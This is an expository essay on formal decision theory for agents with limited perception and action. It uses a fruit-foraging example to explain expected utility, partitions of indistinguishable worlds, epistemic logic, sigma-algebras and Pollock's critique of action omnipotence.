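# Agents with limited perception and action: formal models, best actions and expected utility over indistinguishable worlds

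## Worlds, percepts, actions and utilities

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. *Agents and Environments* (Poole and Mackworth) counts people, dogs, worms, lamps and corporations as agents. Nearly all such agents perceive only part of the world and can take only some of the actions that might help. So an agent often has to choose one action for several worlds it cannot tell apart, even though an action that suits one may be disastrous in another.

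Statisticians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all modelled agents with limited perception and action, and their models differ more in notation than in substance. They share a set of worlds, a set of actions, a utility, a prior, a perception map and a policy. The example of a forager who comes across a fruit illustrates all six.

### The forager

The fruit is red or green, and it is ripe or toxic, which gives four *worlds*. A world is a complete description of everything relevant to the choice except the agent's own action. W is the set of worlds, and w is any one of them. The forager can eat the fruit or leave it, and these two options form the *action set*, A. The choice does not affect which world is actual, so a toxic fruit is still toxic if the forager leaves it.

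The *utility* u(w, a) is a number that measures how good the result of action a is in world w. Eating a ripe fruit has utility +10, eating a toxic one has utility −20, and leaving the fruit always has utility 0. Before looking, the forager also has some idea of how common each kind of fruit is. The *prior* represents this as a probability P(w) for each of the four worlds, and these probabilities add up to 1.

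| World | Prior | What the forager sees | Utility of eating | Utility of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red-ripe | 0.4 | red | +10 | 0 |
| red-toxic | 0.1 | red | −20 | 0 |
| green-ripe | 0.1 | green | +10 | 0 |
| green-toxic | 0.4 | green | −20 | 0 |

The difficulty comes from the percepts in the middle column. A *percept* is what the agent receives from the world at a moment, and the *perception map* p assigns a percept to each world. The forager sees only colour, so p(red-ripe) and p(red-toxic) are both "red", and the two green worlds share the percept "green".

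A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action (or a lottery over actions) to each percept, not to each world. "Eat it if it's red" is a policy for this forager, but "eat it if it's ripe" is not, because the forager can't perceive ripeness.

### From a percept to an expected utility

Once the forager sees red, the two green worlds drop out. The two that remain have prior probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.5, so the forager divides each of them by 0.5 to make them add up to 1 again. The results are *conditional probabilities*: the probability of ripe given red, written P(ripe | red), is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and P(toxic | red) is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. For green the same arithmetic gives 0.2 for ripe and 0.8 for toxic. In general, if o is the percept, then

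P(w | o) = P(w) / P(o) for every world w with p(w) = o, and 0 for every other world,

where P(o) is the total prior probability of the worlds that yield o.

Senses can also make mistakes. In that case the perception map assigns each world a probability distribution over percepts, P(o | w), and Bayes' rule takes the place of the simple division:

P(w | o) = P(w) × P(o | w) / P(o).

Suppose that the forager never mistakes a fruit's colour in daylight but does so one time in ten at dusk. A fruit that looks red at dusk is then ripe with probability 0.74 instead of the original 0.8, because a few that look red are really green.

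An *expected value* is an average that counts each possible number in proportion to its probability. Apply it to utilities and the result is the *expected utility* of an action given a percept:

EU(a | o) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w | o) × u(w, a).

If the forager sees red, the expected utility of eating is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4. If it sees green, the expected utility of eating is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14. Leaving the fruit has an expected utility of 0 in both cases, so by this standard the forager should eat red fruit and leave green fruit.

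If q is the probability that the fruit is ripe, eating it has an expected utility of 10q − 20(1 − q). Because the loss from eating an unripe fruit is twice the gain from eating a ripe one, this is above zero only when q is more than two thirds. The forager should therefore leave a fruit that is 60 percent likely to be ripe, even though it is more likely ripe than not.

Policies have expected utilities too. Here the average runs over all the worlds, with the prior as weights, and the action in each world is whatever the policy assigns to the percept that the world yields:

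EU(π) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × u(w, π(p(w))).

With two percepts and two actions, there are four policies that use no lottery. Eating only red fruit scores +2, which is half of +4, because half of all fruits are red. Leaving everything scores 0. Eating everything scores −5, and eating only green fruit scores −7.

An agent can find the best policy by taking the percepts one at a time and picking the action with the highest expected utility given each. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, sets up the same one-shot model and points out that the overall average splits into a separate term for each percept, so what the forager does on seeing green has no effect on the term for red. This works because the forager acts once and the prior stays fixed. Simeone explicitly assumes that the agent cannot alter the distribution of states or how states produce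 observations.

### Where the parts come from

This way of modelling worlds and choices goes back to the statistician Leonard J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) summarises his system as a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. An act is a function that maps each state to the consequence that would follow. The list omits probabilities and utilities because Savage proved that they can be derived from preferences that meet certain conditions. Thoma notes in a chapter on decision theory that, since Savage's book, it has been standard to draw a decision problem as a matrix with the actions along one side, the states along the other and the outcomes inside. The forager's table is such a matrix, with two extra columns for the prior and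 the percept.

Savage's list does not include perception, and his own example shows how he managed without it. In *Savage's Omelet* (put online by Cambridge University Press in 2022), Jeffrey calls it the only example in the book. Your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you offer to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and you can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unseen. Using the saucer amounts to a small policy, "look, then add the egg if it is good", but Savage treats it as a single act, like the other two options.

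The same approach works for the forager. Under a fixed policy, each world leads to a percept, the percept to an action, and the action to a consequence, so the policy is an act in Savage's sense. The perception map determines which acts are open to the agent. A forager who could see toxicity as well as colour could carry out any of the sixteen ways to assign "eat" or "leave" to the four worlds. The actual forager sees only colour and has to treat both red worlds alike and both green worlds alike, which leaves four possible acts.

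Researchers in artificial intelligence made perception an explicit part of the model, because anyone who builds an agent has to give it sensors. In their chapter on agent architecture in *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Genesereth and Nilsson (1987) first describe "tropistic" agents, whose action depends only on the present percept, and then "hysteretic" agents, which also carry an internal state from one moment to the next. Wooldridge builds on that chapter in *Intelligent Agents*. He splits an agent into two functions, *see*, which maps states of the environment to percepts, and *action*, which maps sequences of percepts to actions. His simplest case is a thermostat with two percepts, "too cold" and "temperature OK", and two actions, "heating on" and "heating off". The forager's policy is also a special case of *action*, in which the sequence contains a single percept.

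Wooldridge's two functions describe what an agent does, but not how well it does it. Russell and Norvig, in a textbook chapter with the same title as Wooldridge's, add a standard of success called the performance measure. They write that what is rational at a given time depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the actions it can perform and the percepts it has received so far. These correspond closely to u, P, A and o respectively. For each possible percept sequence, their rational agent picks the action that it expects to maximise the performance measure.

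| Term | Savage | Wooldridge | Russell and Norvig | Simeone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| world | state of the world | environment state | environment state | state |
| percept | (none) | percept | percept | observation |
| policy | a kind of act | *action* function | agent function | policy |
| utility | utility of a consequence | (none) | performance measure | utility or reward |
| prior | subjective probability | (none) | prior knowledge | state distribution |

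Some writers use costs instead of utilities, a cost being a utility with its sign reversed. In *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026), for example, the agent minimizes expected cost, whereas the forager maximizes expected utility.

### Three kinds of limit

The model lets us distinguish limits on perception, action and computation. Each can keep an agent from doing as well as it might, and each calls for a different remedy.

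The forager sees colour perfectly but cannot tell ripe fruit from toxic fruit of the same colour. Poole and Mackworth note more generally that reliable sensors can still leave the state of the world ambiguous. The model represents the forager's perceptual limit entirely through the map p.

The set A represents the limits on what an agent can do. The forager can eat the fruit or leave it, but cannot cook it or test it by feeding a piece to something else first. Wooldridge adds that an action in the repertoire may not be available in every situation. For example, an agent can only lift a table that is light enough. An action may also turn out differently from what the agent intended. Poole and Mackworth distinguish the command that a controller issues from the action that the body carries out. Their example is a robot that is commanded to travel east at one metre per second and travels roughly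 east at roughly that speed. Limits on action can make perception worthless. A forager that can only leave the fruit scores 0 whether it has perfect knowledge of the fruit's toxicity or is blindfolded.

Anyone can do the sums in the forager's problem, but computation quickly becomes a limit as the problem grows. A forager who looks at twenty fruits in a row, and lets each choice depend on all the colours so far, faces more than a million possible colour sequences by the twentieth fruit, and a complete policy needs an entry for every one. Russell and Norvig separate the agent function, the abstract table from percept sequences to actions, from the agent program, which has to run on a physical machine and produce the entries. A table can be well defined even when no program that fits on the machine can produce it. W, p, A, u and P do not represent this limit. To represent it, a theorist has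 to include the program and the machine in the model, as Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian did in 1995.

A forager can fall ill because of limited perception, limited actions or a miscalculation. A forager who eats a red fruit without being able to tell that it is toxic is limited by perception and, given the figures above, has made no mistake. If the forager could tell that the fruit was toxic but was starving and had nothing else to eat, the cause is the limited set of actions. A forager who knows the prior, sees that a fruit is green and eats it has miscalculated the expected utility.

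### What the model leaves open

So far, the best action has been the one with the highest expected utility given the percept, but there are other definitions. If the best action is the one that actually turns out best, the forager should leave a red fruit that happens to be toxic. A very cautious forager, who compares actions by their worst possible result, would leave every fruit, since eating can always end at −20. Russell and Norvig favor expected utility for a practical reason. They write that nobody could design an agent to always choose the action that turns out best after the fact. In their example, a man crosses an empty street in Paris to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet and crushes him. He was not irrational to cross. Their argument is a good reason not to blame the man, but it is harder to say whether it also makes expected utility the right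 standard for an agent that cannot tell its worlds apart.

It is also unclear what the +4 measures, since each red fruit gives a forager either +10 or −20. If 0.8 is the share of red fruits in the forest that are ripe, then +4 is roughly what a forager would average over a long run of red fruits. But 0.8 might instead be the forager's degree of confidence that this one fruit is ripe, in which case there is no long run to average over.

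## Which worlds an agent cannot tell apart

The two worlds that look red to the forager, red-ripe and red-toxic, form a *cell*. The cell of a world w is the set of worlds that yield the same percept as w:

c(w) = the set of all worlds v with p(v) = p(w).

The forager has two cells, {red-ripe, red-toxic} and {green-ripe, green-toxic}, and it cannot tell apart two worlds in the same cell, even by looking for a long time in good light.

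### Partitions and refinement

If the perception map gives each world exactly one percept, "yields the same percept as" is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every world has the same percept as itself), symmetric (if w has the same percept as v, then v has the same percept as w) and transitive (if w has the same percept as v, and v the same as x, then w has the same percept as x). Like every equivalence relation, it divides its set into a *partition*, a collection of cells in which each world belongs to exactly one cell. The names of the percepts don't matter. A forager who saw every red fruit as green and every green fruit as red would have the same two cells and could carry out the same four policies.

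One perception map is a *refinement* of another if each of its cells lies inside a cell of the other map. Suppose toxic red fruit smells of vinegar and other fruit has no smell. A forager that can see and smell then has three cells, {red-ripe}, {red-toxic} and {green-ripe, green-toxic}, which refine the two cells of a forager that can only see. The forager that can smell can always ignore the smell, which is roughly why refinement never lowers the value an agent can attain.

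For many pairs of maps, neither refines the other. A colour-blind forager who could smell toxicity in every fruit would have the cells {red-ripe, green-ripe} and {red-toxic, green-toxic}, and neither cell fits inside a colour cell or contains one. Claude Shannon's information theory would rank the two maps as equal, since each splits the prior in half and so provides one bit. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) contrasts Shannon's measure, which puts all information on one scale, with refinement, which leaves some pairs of partitions unranked. Leaving such pairs unranked seems right, because someone who wants to eat the fruit would rather smell toxicity, while someone who wants to make red dye would rather see colour.

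If the two foragers pooled their senses, they could tell all four worlds apart. An event is *common knowledge* when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) represents common knowledge by the finest partition that both agents' partitions refine. For these two foragers, that partition has a single cell containing all four worlds, so without talking they have no common knowledge about the fruit in front of them.

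### What the agent knows

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, treats an event as a set of worlds. "The fruit is red" is {red-ripe, red-toxic}. An agent knows an event E at world w if the cell of w lies entirely inside E, so that E holds in every world the agent cannot rule out. K(E), the event that the agent knows E, is then

K(E) = the set of all worlds w such that c(w) lies inside E.

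In the world red-ripe, the forager knows that the fruit is red but not that it is ripe, because red-toxic is in the same cell. The forager gives "ripe" a probability of 0.8, but on this definition even a probability of 0.999 is not knowledge if the fruit isn't ripe in some world in the cell.

Three properties of knowledge follow from the partition. First, an agent knows only truths, because w belongs to its own cell and so lies inside E if the whole cell does. Second, an agent that knows E also knows that it knows E. Every world in the cell of w has the same cell, so the agent knows E at all of them. K(E) therefore holds throughout the cell, which means that the agent knows K(E) at w. Third, an agent that doesn't know E knows that it doesn't. If the cell of w isn't contained in E, the agent doesn't know E at any world in that cell, so at w it knows that it doesn't know E.

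The definition also makes the agent know every logical consequence of what it knows, since a cell that lies inside E also lies inside any larger event that contains E. Williamson remarks in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that this seems far beyond even the cleverest people. The definition therefore describes what follows from a percept, whether or not the agent has the time and memory to work it out.

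### Noisy senses

At dusk the forager mistakes the colour one time in ten, and every fruit can look either red or green. A percept of red then rules out none of the four worlds and only changes their probabilities, to 0.72 for red-ripe, 0.18 for red-toxic, 0.02 for green-ripe and 0.08 for green-toxic. In the strict sense the forager no longer knows even that the fruit is red, so the knowledge operator is nearly useless under this noise. The forager can still use expected utility to decide, with hardly more difficulty than before. Eating has an expected utility of 0.74 × 10 + 0.26 × (−20) = +2.2, so the forager should still eat.

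Treating the noise as part of the world restores the partition. *Selling supplemental information* (2025), an economic model of a buyer with private information, follows a construction by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica. It pairs each world with a random number x between 0 and 1 that is independent of the world, and defines a signal as a partition of the pairs. For the forager at dusk, x can stand for whatever makes eyes fail. The forager sees the true colour if x is below 0.9 and the wrong one otherwise, so each pair yields exactly one percept. The cell for "red" contains the red worlds with x below 0.9 and the green worlds with x at 0.9 or above. The three properties of knowledge hold again, but on seeing red the forager knows only that either the fruit is red and the eyes are working or it is green and they are not.

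Two worlds may be indistinguishable because they produce the same distribution of percepts, or because both remain possible after one particular percept. These notions are the same when senses are perfect but differ when senses are noisy, and Meng and colleagues define them separately. At dusk, red-ripe and red-toxic produce the same distribution, since each looks red nine times in ten. Red-ripe and green-toxic produce different distributions, but both remain possible after the forager sees red.

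The difference matters if the forager looks again. If the errors on successive glances are independent, three glances that all show red raise the odds that the fruit is red to 729 to 1, and the probability that it is ripe from 0.74 to about 0.799. Further glances can bring that probability closer to 0.8 but never past it. Looking longer can distinguish worlds with different distributions of percepts to any degree of confidence, but it cannot distinguish worlds with the same distribution. An engineer deciding whether a better camera is needed should therefore compare the worlds' percept distributions, while an agent that has to act on what it has just seen needs to know which worlds remain possible and how probable each one is.

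### Shades that run into each other

A hundred fruits in a row can run from deep red to deep green in steps so small that nobody can tell a fruit from its neighbour, although the first and last are obviously different. So being unable to tell things apart is not always transitive, since A can look just like B, and B just like C, although A and C look different. Having the same percept is transitive, so a partition cannot represent such cases.

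Williamson uses a line of people in order of height to make the same point, and then turns it into a model of knowledge. An observer looks from a distance at a clock with one hand and no markings. Suppose the hand has sixty possible positions and the observer can rule out only those more than five steps from the true one. If the hand is at 15, the observer knows that it is somewhere from 10 to 20. For all the observer knows, it is at 18. But if it were at 18, the observer would know only that it was somewhere from 13 to 23, not that it was from 10 to 20. So when the hand is at 15, the observer knows that it is from 10 to 20 but doesn't know that they know this. When the hand is at 18, the observer doesn't know that it is from 10 to 20. But they can't rule out that it is at 15, in which case they would know, so they don't know that they don't know. The model therefore keeps only one of the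 three properties, that what an agent knows is true.

The model rests on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error. *Why Williamson's Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment*, on the philosophy site 3:16 AM, explains this with a slow process divided into stages too alike to tell apart. If you know at one stage that some condition holds, it must still hold at the next, because otherwise your belief was too close to error to count as knowledge. In the case of the hundred fruits, you know that the first fruit is nearer to red than to green. If you always know what you know, you also know that you know it. The margin for error then requires that you know it at the second fruit as well. The same reasoning applies to each later fruit, so you would eventually know that a fruit is nearer to red when it is in fact nearer to green. That is impossible,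 so either knowledge sometimes lacks the margin or, as Williamson concludes, people sometimes know things without knowing that they know them.

Some philosophers reject the margin. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that Williamson's argument for it fails in some cases of inexact knowledge, because the quantity has the same value in all the nearby cases. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, accepts the margin for a single inexact act of perception but not for the agent's knowledge as a whole. Williamson himself describes a defence he finds in Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker, on which an observer's internal state carries information about the clock when conditions are normal. If the state guarantees, under normal conditions, that the hand is between 10 and 20, it also guarantees that the observer knows this, so the observer knows that they know.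 Williamson replies that what counts as normal can vary from one world to another.

To answer the objection that the clock model is too simple, Williamson proves a more general result. He lets worlds differ in many other ways, including how good the observer's eyesight is, but assumes that turning the clock leaves the structure of the whole collection of worlds unchanged. He also assumes that an observer who can't rule out a larger turn can't rule out a smaller one. Under these conditions, if indistinguishability is transitive, the observer can tell apart either all the worlds that differ only by a turn or none of them. So indistinguishability is not transitive when the observer's eyesight gives some but not complete information about the hand's position.

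The proof doesn't apply to a perception map with several cells, because such a map breaks the symmetry. A sensor that reports the position in blocks of five (0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on) separates 4 from 5 but not 0 from 4. Williamson thinks that giving up the symmetry looks ad hoc. That is a fair objection for human eyesight, but digital sensors do work this way. Wooldridge's thermostat, for example, has such a threshold between "too cold" and "temperature OK". The partition also assumes that the agent can identify its own percept exactly. A program that reads a number from a register can usually do that, but a person asked precisely how red a fruit looks probably can't.

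### Information that makes an agent worse off

The clock observer seems to miss an obvious inference. When the hand is at 15, the observer can rule out every position outside 10 to 20, and only 15 leaves exactly that range. An observer who knew exactly which positions they could rule out could therefore work out that the hand was at 15. On Williamson's account, a real observer lacks that exact knowledge. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) studies agents who fail to make such inferences and treats the failure as an error in processing information.

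Geanakoplos replaces the partition with a function that assigns to each world the set of worlds the agent considers possible there, and these sets may overlap. In one of his examples, a decaying ozone layer would give off gamma rays. Scientists who detect the rays conclude that the layer is decaying, but if there are no rays, they never think to look for them and remain unsure. A perfect reasoner would notice the absence of rays and conclude that the layer was intact.

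Errors of this kind can make information harmful. Geanakoplos gives a numerical example with three abstract states, which one can picture as a dial pointing low, middle or high. The agent may bet that the dial points to the middle. A correct bet pays +1, a wrong one pays −1, and not betting pays 0.

| Dial | Prior | What the agent considers possible | Actual payoff of betting | Expected payoff as the agent sees it |
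|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 2/7 | low or middle | −1 | +1/5 |
| middle | 3/7 | middle | +1 | +1 |
| high | 2/7 | middle or high | −1 | +1/5 |

When the dial is low, the agent compares a weight of 3 for middle with a weight of 2 for low, and bets. When the dial is high, the agent makes the same comparison between middle and high, and bets. When the dial is in the middle, the agent knows this and bets. So the agent always bets, and loses 1/7 on average. Without looking at the dial, the agent would have foreseen this loss and refused the bet, so looking leaves it 1/7 worse off on average.

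"Middle" counts in favor of betting in all three calculations, but it is the true state only three times in seven. In a partition, each world enters exactly one calculation, so Simeone could split the overall average into one term per percept. Here the terms overlap, so the expected payoffs the agent calculates do not add up to the payoff it actually gets.

This agent's senses give it enough information to tell the three positions apart, since what it considers possible is different in each. When the dial is low, it could reason, "If the dial were in the middle, I would be certain of it, and I'm not, so it must be low." An agent that reasoned this way would bet only when the dial is in the middle and would earn 3/7 on average.

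Geanakoplos also proves that more information never lowers an agent's average payoff, in any decision problem, if the agent meets three conditions. It never rules out the true world, it always knows what it knows, and any two of its sets of possible worlds either share no worlds or one contains the other. If the agent breaks any of these conditions, it would do better with less information in some decision problem. The ozone scientists meet all three, so more information never hurts them on average, even though their information does not form a partition. The agent with the dial breaks the third, because "low or middle" overlaps "middle or high" and neither contains the other. The clock observer's ranges overlap in the same way, so an observer who took them at face value would lose from looking at the clock in at least some bets.

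### When worlds form a continuum

Real fruit has more than two colours. If the forager's eyes register shade as a number from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many percepts, and each exact shade may have a prior probability of zero. Conditioning on such a shade would require dividing by zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two ways to extend the model. One keeps the partition and requires every cell to have positive probability, which excludes sensors with continuous readings. The other describes information by the events whose occurrence the agent can determine, instead of by cells.

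*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) explains the second approach through *distinctions*. A set of worlds is a distinction if the agent's internal state determines whether the actual world belongs to it. With finitely many cells, the distinctions are the unions of cells, plus the empty set. The forager in daylight has four: red, green, "any fruit" and "no fruit at all". If an agent can make a distinction, it can also make the opposite one, and it can combine several distinctions with "or". A *sigma-algebra* is a family of sets with these properties, extended to infinite sequences. It contains the empty set, the complement of each member and the union of any sequence of members.

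In the finite case, the cells and the distinctions determine each other, so either can be used. With a continuum of worlds, two agents can have the same cells but different distinctions, so we need their sigma-algebras to describe which questions each can answer. Suppose one agent can answer any question of the form "Is the shade exactly 0.37?" and can combine a sequence of such answers, while another can answer any question of the form "Is the shade below 0.5?" Both have cells that contain a single shade. But the first agent can never settle whether the shade is below 0.5, because there are too many shades on either side to list in a sequence.

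The sigma-algebra generated by a partition can misrepresent what an agent knows. Perfect information about the shade corresponds to the partition into single shades. The smallest sigma-algebra containing every single shade is the family of distinctions of the agent limited to exact values, and it does not contain "below 0.5". The coarse partition into "below 0.5" and "0.5 or above" generates a sigma-algebra that does. If these sigma-algebras represented what agents know, an agent with perfect information could not bet on which half the shade was in, while an agent with poor information could. Dubra and Echenique (2004), in *Information is not about measurability*, present a paradox of this sort, in which a decision-maker prefers less information to more. In the working-paper version, *Measurability Is Not About Information*, they attribute it to the fact that the sigma-algebra a partition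 generates can omit events that the agent is able to know.

The paradox is a reason to choose the sigma-algebra carefully. The standard choice, used in *On the Structure of Information*, is all the measurable events that the partition lets the agent know, instead of the smallest family that contains the cells. *Information and σ-algebras* (Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro, 2013) shows that a larger sigma-algebra does mean more information as long as a sequence of events is enough to generate it. A sensor that reports an ordinary number meets this condition, so the paradox does not arise if we start from the sensor. *Formalization of Information* argues that Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's methods for converting partitions into sigma-algebras and back rest on two different ideas of information, one as knowledge and the other as belief, which may be false.

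### What an agent can find out by acting

In the early twentieth century the biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it exists for a particular animal, made up of what the animal can perceive and affect. One of his illustrations contrasts a bee's surroundings as a human sees them with the few aspects the bee perceives. Ay and Löhr turn this idea into a definition. In their model the world produces a sensor reading, which affects the agent's internal state. That state leads to an action, and the action changes the world, which produces the next reading. Each step may be random.

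A single reading lets the agent distinguish some worlds from others. Ay and Löhr define these distinctions by the probability of each reading in each world, so they treat worlds with the same distribution of percepts as indistinguishable. The forager can distinguish only red from green with one reading, whether in daylight or at dusk.

But an agent can also act and then observe again. Suppose the forager feels ill an hour after eating a toxic fruit. Red-ripe and red-toxic give the same percept now, but they lead to different percepts later if the forager eats. Ay and Löhr therefore call two worlds *sensory equivalent* only if every possible sequence of actions would produce the same distribution of sensor readings in both. They call the collection of distinctions that respect this equivalence the intrinsic sigma-algebra, and propose it as the definition of the Umwelt. Under this definition,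 toxicity is part of the forager's Umwelt even though the forager cannot see it. If the forager had the same senses but could only leave the fruit, toxicity would not be part of its Umwelt.

This definition is generous because it counts a distinction if some sequence of actions would reveal it, even if the agent would never choose that sequence or would die of it. It also compares probabilities of readings, but an agent that eats a fruit gets one series of readings and cannot go back to try another. The forager can use the experience on the next fruit only by remembering it. Its choice about the fruit in hand still depends on the cell, which contains both red-ripe and red-toxic. Ay and Löhr say that they are describing what the agent could find out in principle. They also leave open how the agent's body would register a distinction. One sensor may respond to A and another to B without any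 part of the agent responding to "A and B".

An outside observer who knows how the world works can attribute distinctions to an agent that the agent could never discover. Ay and Löhr show this with a world of five states and an agent that only watches. State 2 always gives the reading 0, state 3 always gives 1, and states 1, 4 and 5 give either reading with equal probability. State 1 leads to 2 or 3 with equal probability, states 2 and 3 both lead to 4, and states 4 and 5 never change. An agent that starts in state 1 gets random readings forever, because its second state is equally likely to be 2 or 3. So does an agent that starts in state 4 or 5. The agent therefore can never tell state 1 from state 4 by its readings. An observer who knows the transitions can distinguish them because state 1 leads to states 2 and 3, which give different readings.

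Ay and Löhr choose the coarser division as their account of the Umwelt, even though the outsider's finer one respects how the world really changes. They prove that another set of dynamics, using only the agent's own distinctions, always predicts exactly the same readings for every sequence of actions, provided that the set of worlds is compact (roughly, bounded and without gaps at its edges) and the sensors and the world's dynamics are continuous. In the five-state example, the agent can suppose that state 1 behaves just as state 4 does, and it will never get a reading inconsistent with this.

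In this definition, actions matter only through their effects on later readings. Ay and Löhr defend this by comparing a passive observer, which can perceive but not act, with a blind actor, which can act but not perceive. If the Umwelt contained only distinctions that an agent can both perceive and affect, neither agent would have one, which seems wrong for an observer watching a rich world. If it contained everything that an agent can either perceive or affect, the blind actor's Umwelt would consist of effects that only others could notice. Under the intrinsic sigma-algebra, the passive observer has an Umwelt and the blind actor has none, however much it changes the world.

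## Which actions and policies are available

The forager's cells limit what it can do as well as what it can know. Because every world in a cell yields the same percept, a policy must assign the same action to all of them, so a forager that eats red-ripe fruit also eats red-toxic fruit.

### One action for each cell

Sixteen rules assign "eat" or "leave" to each of the four worlds. The forager's policies are the four rules that assign the same action to both worlds in each cell.

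| Policy | red-ripe | red-toxic | green-ripe | green-toxic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always eat | eat | eat | eat | eat | −5 |
| always leave | leave | leave | leave | leave | 0 |
| eat if red | eat | eat | leave | leave | +2 |
| eat if green | leave | leave | eat | eat | −7 |

The other twelve rules can be scored by adding up what each world contributes to expected utility. Eating in red-ripe contributes 0.4 × 10 = +4, in red-toxic −2, in green-ripe +1 and in green-toxic −8. Leaving the fruit contributes nothing. A forager that sees only colour can't get the +4 without the −2, because both worlds are in the red cell. Three of the sixteen rules score more than +2, but the forager can't follow them because each treats two worlds in the same cell differently.

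In general, k actions, n worlds and m cells give k^n rules but only k^m policies. Refining the perception map adds policies and removes none. The forager that can also smell vinegar on toxic red fruit has three cells and so eight policies. These include the original four and "eat red fruit that has no smell", which scores +4. The colour-blind forager that can smell whether each fruit is toxic has only four policies, and shares only two of them, "always eat" and "always leave", with the forager that sees colour.

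The agent must behave the same way in every world within a cell, though the results can differ greatly. If its senses are noisy or its policy uses a lottery, the probability of each action must be the same in all of those worlds. For example, a forager that eats whatever looks red at dusk eats nine in ten of the red fruits and one in ten of the green ones, and these proportions are the same for ripe and toxic fruit of each colour.

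*Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) models a more practical case, a robot that helps people with restricted mobility put on a coat. The robot can dress the person slowly or fast, and dressing fast is more likely to fail if the person is unhappy with how things are going. A camera system predicts, sometimes wrongly, whether the person is content. The person's true state is a variable in the model, but the robot can't observe it, so its policy can depend on the prediction and not on the true state. A robot that dresses people fast whenever the prediction is "content" will therefore hurry some people who are not content.

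### Why every world in a cell needs the same options

The forager has so far been able to eat the fruit in all four worlds. But suppose toxic fruit has a shell too hard to bite through. The policy "eat if red" then assigns an impossible action to red-toxic. If the forager can see the shell, red-ripe and red-toxic produce different percepts and don't belong in the same cell. If it can't, it will discover the shell only by biting, so the action it chooses is *trying* to bite, which it can do in every world.

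Models usually avoid the problem by requiring the same actions to be available throughout a cell. Game theorists likewise require a player to have the same moves at all positions in a game tree that the player can't tell apart. Without this rule, the list of available actions could carry information that the perception map leaves out. For example, if a failed bite scores 0, trying a red fruit is worth 0.8 × 10 = +8 and trying a green one is worth 0.2 × 10 = +2, so the forager should try every fruit. This policy scores +5, the same as "eat if ripe" would, because the shell keeps the forager from eating toxic fruit, which it can't tell from ripe fruit by sight. A modeller who deleted "eat" from the two toxic worlds could easily miss how much the change helps the forager.

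An agent can also learn about its situation by attempting an action. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque's *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* uses a logical language in which each action has preconditions. In one example, an agent can pick up an object only if its hands are empty, it is next to the object and the object isn't heavy. Once it has picked up the object, it can rule out every situation in which it couldn't have done so, and therefore knows that the object wasn't heavy. But it learns this only after choosing the action, as the forager does when it feels ill an hour after eating.

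### Choosing an action that may be impossible

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that even describing an option as an attempt, such as "try to bite", isn't always safe, and that decision theory ignores the difficulty. He objects that the theory ranks an action by what would happen if the agent performed it. He calls the assumption that agents can always do what they choose *action omnipotence*. Suppose you would rather go to a movie than stay home with a book, but you can only get there by bus, and there's a 50 percent chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the movie is an average over outcomes in which you go, so it leaves out the chance that you can't.

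Pollock considers counting only infallible actions as options, but finds that neither simple bodily movements nor decisions work. Someone offers you $10 to wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes, or $100 to wiggle your right one, which is paralysed and may not recover by then. A theory that treats both movements as infallible recommends the right finger, however unlikely it is to recover. Decisions fail because they have consequences that the actions themselves lack. Your decision to run for Congress might anger your wife, though she might then enjoy the campaign.

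Treating the options as attempts solves the problem of the fingers. Trying to move the right one is worth $100 times the probability that it will move, so you should try if that probability is above 0.1. But what you can try depends on what you believe. Suppose you watch someone throw a wooden block into an incinerator, and they then ask you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying, even if they tricked you and the block is still intact, so that someone else could paint it. If instead the block has burned but you think it is in front of some paint sprayers, you can try by flipping their switch. Since you always decide at least a moment before you act, you can't be certain what you will believe, or be able to try, when you act.

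Pollock's solution is to change how we value an action A:

value of A = P(you can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(do nothing, given that you can try A)],

where EV is the expected value. The subtraction matters because some money may arrive whatever you do. Say you will get $10 in any case. A would bring $10 more, but there is only a 50 percent chance that you'll be able to try it, while B would certainly bring $1 more. If you multiply the totals by the chance of being able to try, you get $10 for A and $11 for B, which wrongly favours B. Pollock's formula counts only the extra money and gives $5 for A and $1 for B. The phrase "given that you can try A" removes any value that comes merely from being in a position to try. You can only twirl a $20 bill if you have one, but twirling it doesn't make you any richer.

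The formula can change what the forager should do. Suppose it sees a red fruit across a stream and a safe berry, worth +3, at its feet, and has time for only one. Eating a red fruit has a higher expected utility, +4, but there is a 50 percent chance that a bird will take the fruit before the forager gets there. Under Pollock's formula, crossing is worth 0.5 × 4 = +2, so the forager should eat the berry.

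Pollock proves that his formula ranks actions exactly as expected value ranks policies of the form "try A if you can try A". Such a policy has a condition, like "eat if ripe", but the agent can follow it without perceiving whether the condition holds, because it won't try A if it can't. This makes the objection less damaging. Pollock accepts that some decision theorists leave open what counts as an action, and on their reading he has specified which options to put into the usual theory. The warning for modellers still applies, since anyone who puts "eat" in the action set is assuming that an agent that chooses to eat will succeed.

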